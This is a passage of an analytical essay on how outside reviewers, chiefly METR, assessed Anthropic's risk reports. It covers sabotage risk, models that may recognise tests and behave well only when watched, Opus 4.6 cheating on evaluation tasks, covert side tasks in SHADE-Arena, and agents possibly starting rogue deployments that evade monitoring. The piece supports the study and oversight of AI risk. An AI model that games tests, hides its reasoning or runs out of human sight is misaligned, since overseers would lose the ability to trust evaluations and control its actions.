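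Who writes the counter-case may therefore matter more than whether one exists. Playing devil's advocate didn't help the mock jurors described earlier, so a developer's own staff may not be able to correct their bias by arguing against themselves. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of a case before they read the developer's opinion on either. METR's reviewers had closer contact with Anthropic. Such contact can give reviewers more evidence, but it exposes them to the developer's view earlier. No one appears to have compared verdicts on the same case with and without a counter-case.

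### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Even a sound case can fail if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that this risk is growing because companies make release decisions quickly and AI can now produce coherent safety documents that nobody has fully thought through. A good document used to show that its authors understood the system, but it may no longer do so.

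They propose that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the decision, how the organisation has framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument for safety. The decision-maker should be able to explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise each of these. The statement also records what the person doesn't understand and whether that matters.

The researchers tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that writing out what people needed to understand led to changes in the system and the safety argument. They also devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so no one knows whether a good score predicts a good decision.

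Such tests could check whether a reviewer combines evidence sensibly. An examiner could ask for a verdict based on DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness, then reveal that nine measure nearly the same thing. A reviewer who had counted them as 11 separate results should become noticeably less confident, while one who had already noticed the overlap should keep the same verdict and be able to explain why.

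## What external reviews of developers' risk reports show

The evaluation nonprofit METR has published reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews show professional evaluators weighing real evidence about frontier models, which the experiments on jurors and students do not.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic wrote the pilot report as practice for possible obligations under its safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later Opus 4.6. Both reviews concern sabotage risk, the danger that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the risk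 that Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In September 2026, a separate group of researchers reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

| Subject | Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | Reviewers' view of the evidence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Risk very low but not negligible | Failures on long tasks, alignment tests | Good on ability, weaker on alignment | Agree |
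| Opus 4.6, sabotage | Risk very low but not negligible | Alignment tests, limits on ability | Doubtful on both | Agree |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | Risk very low | Survey of 16 staff | Inadequate | Agree, because of other evidence |
| Mythos 5.1, weapons | Can't replace rare experts | Expert grading and red teaming | Too few experts | Agree |

METR splits each report into claims and grades the problems it finds as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, while a critical issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. The grade therefore depends on what else the reviewers know. For example, an almost worthless survey can be a significant issue rather than a critical one if other evidence supports the same conclusion. METR agreed with the conclusions of all three reports,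 so its finding of no critical issues adds little information.

Neither the reviews nor the first report contains a rule for combining the grades into a verdict. METR complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear which evidence mattered most, and asked it to identify which findings would have changed the conclusion had they come out differently. For instance, Anthropic had counted Opus 4's weakness to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

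### Clean results from a model that may recognise tests

In the pilot report, Anthropic had to explain why its alignment tests would catch a model that behaved well only when observed. It argued that such a model would have to plan its deception, that the plan would appear in the model's written reasoning, and that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.

METR mostly agreed about complex tasks but doubted that recognising a test is a complex task. A model might learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to behave well in anything that looks like a test, without writing down why. This is more likely if developers have penalised suspicious reasoning, since the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the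 pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

The possible pressure weakened the evidence without changing any test result. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

That reason applied less to Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and noted that many test scenarios were newly generated for each run. METR expected the model to recognise even these as artificial, and recorded its view of the claim as "uncertain". It also listed clear examples of misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although METR used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

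None of this misbehaviour came close to a catastrophe, but it suggests that the assessment could miss more serious problems too, so its clean results deserve less weight. METR didn't estimate how much less, but it recommended that Anthropic investigate how often the model recognises tests and how this affects its behaviour.

### One assessment behind three arguments

Anthropic divided the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 into eight pathways and argued that each contributed little. METR noticed that three of the eight arguments relied on the same alignment assessment. Those three concerned a model that deliberately does poor safety research, one that poisons the training data of later models, and one that sabotages decisions inside a major government. METR marked all three "mostly agree" and the other five "agree".

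This is the same kind of overlap as between two refusal benchmarks, but the consequences are less obvious. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assessment has missed a dangerous tendency. If the three arguments share one assessment, all three have a 10% chance of failing together. With three independent assessments, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1%, but the chance that at least one fails is 27%. If a single open pathway is enough for a catastrophe, sharing an assessment doesn't necessarily increase the risk. But three low ratings that share an assessment provide much less reassurance than they seem to, and improving that assessment would strengthen all three arguments.

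METR also treated a correction to one result as evidence about others. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic had reported a worryingly strong result for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An evaluator who scored each item separately would probably have recorded only the first effect.

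### Sixteen employees and three experts

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

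Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The company thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review.

The answer options were a bigger problem for the conclusion. The most sceptical one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even 16 sincere and well-informed answers in that box couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

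METR also worried about bias. The survey's title and opening mentioned the safety level it would help rule out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. That could correct their misunderstandings, but nobody checked whether the other 11 had misunderstood the question too. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, which gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated this issue as minor.

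It gave the small sample the same rating, which seems right. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, the 95% upper bound on the share of all employees who would say yes is about 17%. A larger survey would lower that bound but would still measure only staff opinion. METR doubts that such opinions are well calibrated because of its randomised trials on how AI affects developers' productivity.

Later figures from Anthropic show how hard self-reports are to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over roughly the past year, scores on the company's capability index had grown only 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and a bottleneck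 elsewhere could keep faster individual work from speeding up overall progress by the same amount. But a reviewer who had only the staff poll might have greatly overestimated how much progress had sped up.

The September review of Mythos 5.1 raised a similar objection to expert ratings. The reviewers agreed that the model probably couldn't replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon, but the finding depended heavily on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three had assessed how much the model helped with chemical weapons. By the same 95% bound, if three randomly chosen experts all gave a reassuring answer, as many as 63% of similar experts could still disagree. But these experts examined the model's work, so their grades may be better evidence than the employees' forecasts.

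The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens of text, which cost $50 at public prices. The reviewers estimated that people had received 2 to 10 times more resources than the model. This estimate is rough, since their own wage figures of $150 to $250 an hour give a ratio of 6 to 15 before counting the cost of the model's computing hardware. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model can't do a task if a larger budget would have raised the score.

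### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR's grades for the automated-research section look inconsistent at first.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's view |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in key fields, or come very close | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Agree |

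METR was uncertain about the second step for two reasons. First, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. Second, AI could greatly speed up progress before it automated everything. If models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, the risks that worried Anthropic could arise.

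METR reached the same conclusion from different evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. METR says that without this outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It would also have asked for much more information, and rated some issues as critical if the answers hadn't been reassuring enough.

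A reviewer can believe a claim and reject an argument for it without contradiction. Anthropic's survey had a likelihood ratio not far above 1, while METR's other evidence had a much higher one. Pointing out the weak argument is still useful, because the developer may use it again for a stronger model when the other evidence is no longer available.

The public record is also better evidence for some claims than for others. If a model automated a whole field of science, people would probably notice, so months without such a report are fairly strong evidence that it hasn't happened. Successful sabotage is meant to go unnoticed, so a lack of reports is much weaker evidence against it. METR still gave this evidence some weight in the sabotage review, writing that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The developer couldn't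 have used this evidence in either case when it first decided to release the model.

The later record also doesn't show whether METR's verdicts were correct. Even if the chance of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was 1 in 100, there was a 99% chance that none would occur, so the absence of one barely distinguishes that risk from a risk of 1 in 100,000. Checking a rating of "very low" would require many comparable models and a definition of "very low". METR uses such terms loosely. Its review of the pilot report calls the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. The distinction matters because Anthropic's misalignment rating moved from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

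According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction. Reviewers seem to have continued to accept conclusions while doubting the arguments for them. In late October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* listed an item headed "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

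### New drafts, same verdicts

METR's reviews went through several versions as Anthropic revised its reports. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. Some of those 12 are new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23.

For Opus 4.6, METR published separate reviews of the drafts it received on 11 February and 3 March. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its second review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. The other was that Anthropic hadn't specified clearly enough which abilities sabotage would require. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It was still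 uncertain whether the model could hide such goals, and its overall verdict stayed the same.

Most of the removed issues concerned missing reasons or unclear wording, which Anthropic could fix by editing. The objections about test recognition and the shared assessment needed new experiments, and they remained. It makes sense that the verdict hardly moved, because explaining the same tests more clearly adds only a little evidence about the model.

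Developers' private answers to reviewers sometimes had more effect than edits to the reports. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR first judged the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then shared the results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of environments. A basic check by staff suggested that these environments were no more worrying than the rest, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. Outside readers can see the new grade but can't examine most of the evidence behind it.

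METR also wrote two versions of its review of the automated-research section, but it wrote the second before Anthropic had published its revisions. METR removed one significant and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to explain the missing survey answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. The conclusion again did not change. METR recommends reading the reviews of the original reports, which is sensible because someone who read only the corrected text would not know how the developer first presented its evidence.

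The steady verdicts could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that METR's reviewers had become attached to their first opinions. The paired reviews don't show which explanation is right, because METR read the earlier draft first each time and the text changed between readings. No separate team read only the later draft or saw the same items in reverse order, so the reviews provide no evidence about order effects.

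### METR's own assessment

When METR reviews a developer's report, the developer has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. METR chose both for its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand security and monitoring.

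The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR grouped its six main findings under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation: means (what harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

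METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), for example, it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool monitors.

This structure makes it easier to see which evidence the verdict depends on. A robust rogue deployment requires all three elements, so strong evidence that the agents lack the means rules it out, even if the evidence about motive is poor. Alignment tests that a model might recognise therefore matter less here than in Anthropic's reports. But the conclusion will stop holding as models become more capable, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

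The two kinds of review can also give readers very different impressions of the danger. In March, METR agreed that a persistent rogue deployment of Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. In May, it reported that agents at the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments during roughly the same weeks. Both can be true, because a small deployment might do little harm before someone found it, and the later assessment also covered other models.

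METR conducted its next deep investigation at Anthropic from August to October 2026, to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. Benchmark scores grew 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its overall conclusion was less precise: roughly a doubling, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

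In April, METR objected that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility of rapid acceleration before full automation. By November, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of an acceleration that had already happened while people still directed the work. This supports the objection, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because the later findings concern newer models.

### Who controls what readers see

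A favourable review is weaker evidence if an unfavourable one would not have been published. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so outsiders could have asked why if one was never published.

For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, the companies couldn't veto the public report, but any of them could leave the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that it needs good working relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises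 makes them easier to judge.

Reviewers also depend on the developer to tell the truth. During the pilot review, METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it managed to interview only one and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. The correction about training pressure shows that persistent questions can expose an honest mistake, but this process probably wouldn't stop a developer determined to mislead.

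The September reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had even less evidence, because they used only public sources. Their agreement therefore adds little independent support, since they too would have missed any unfavourable result that Anthropic had kept private. They objected that Anthropic had arranged outside checks for other dangers, such as autonomy, but had disclosed none for chemical and biological weapons.

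Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily make their verdicts easier for readers to check. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its autumn investigation. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster.

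METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026) reprints in German, adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into an overall picture. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. METR did include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could probably also state how far each redacted item moved its estimate. Readers could then see how it combined the evidence without learning what the evidence was.
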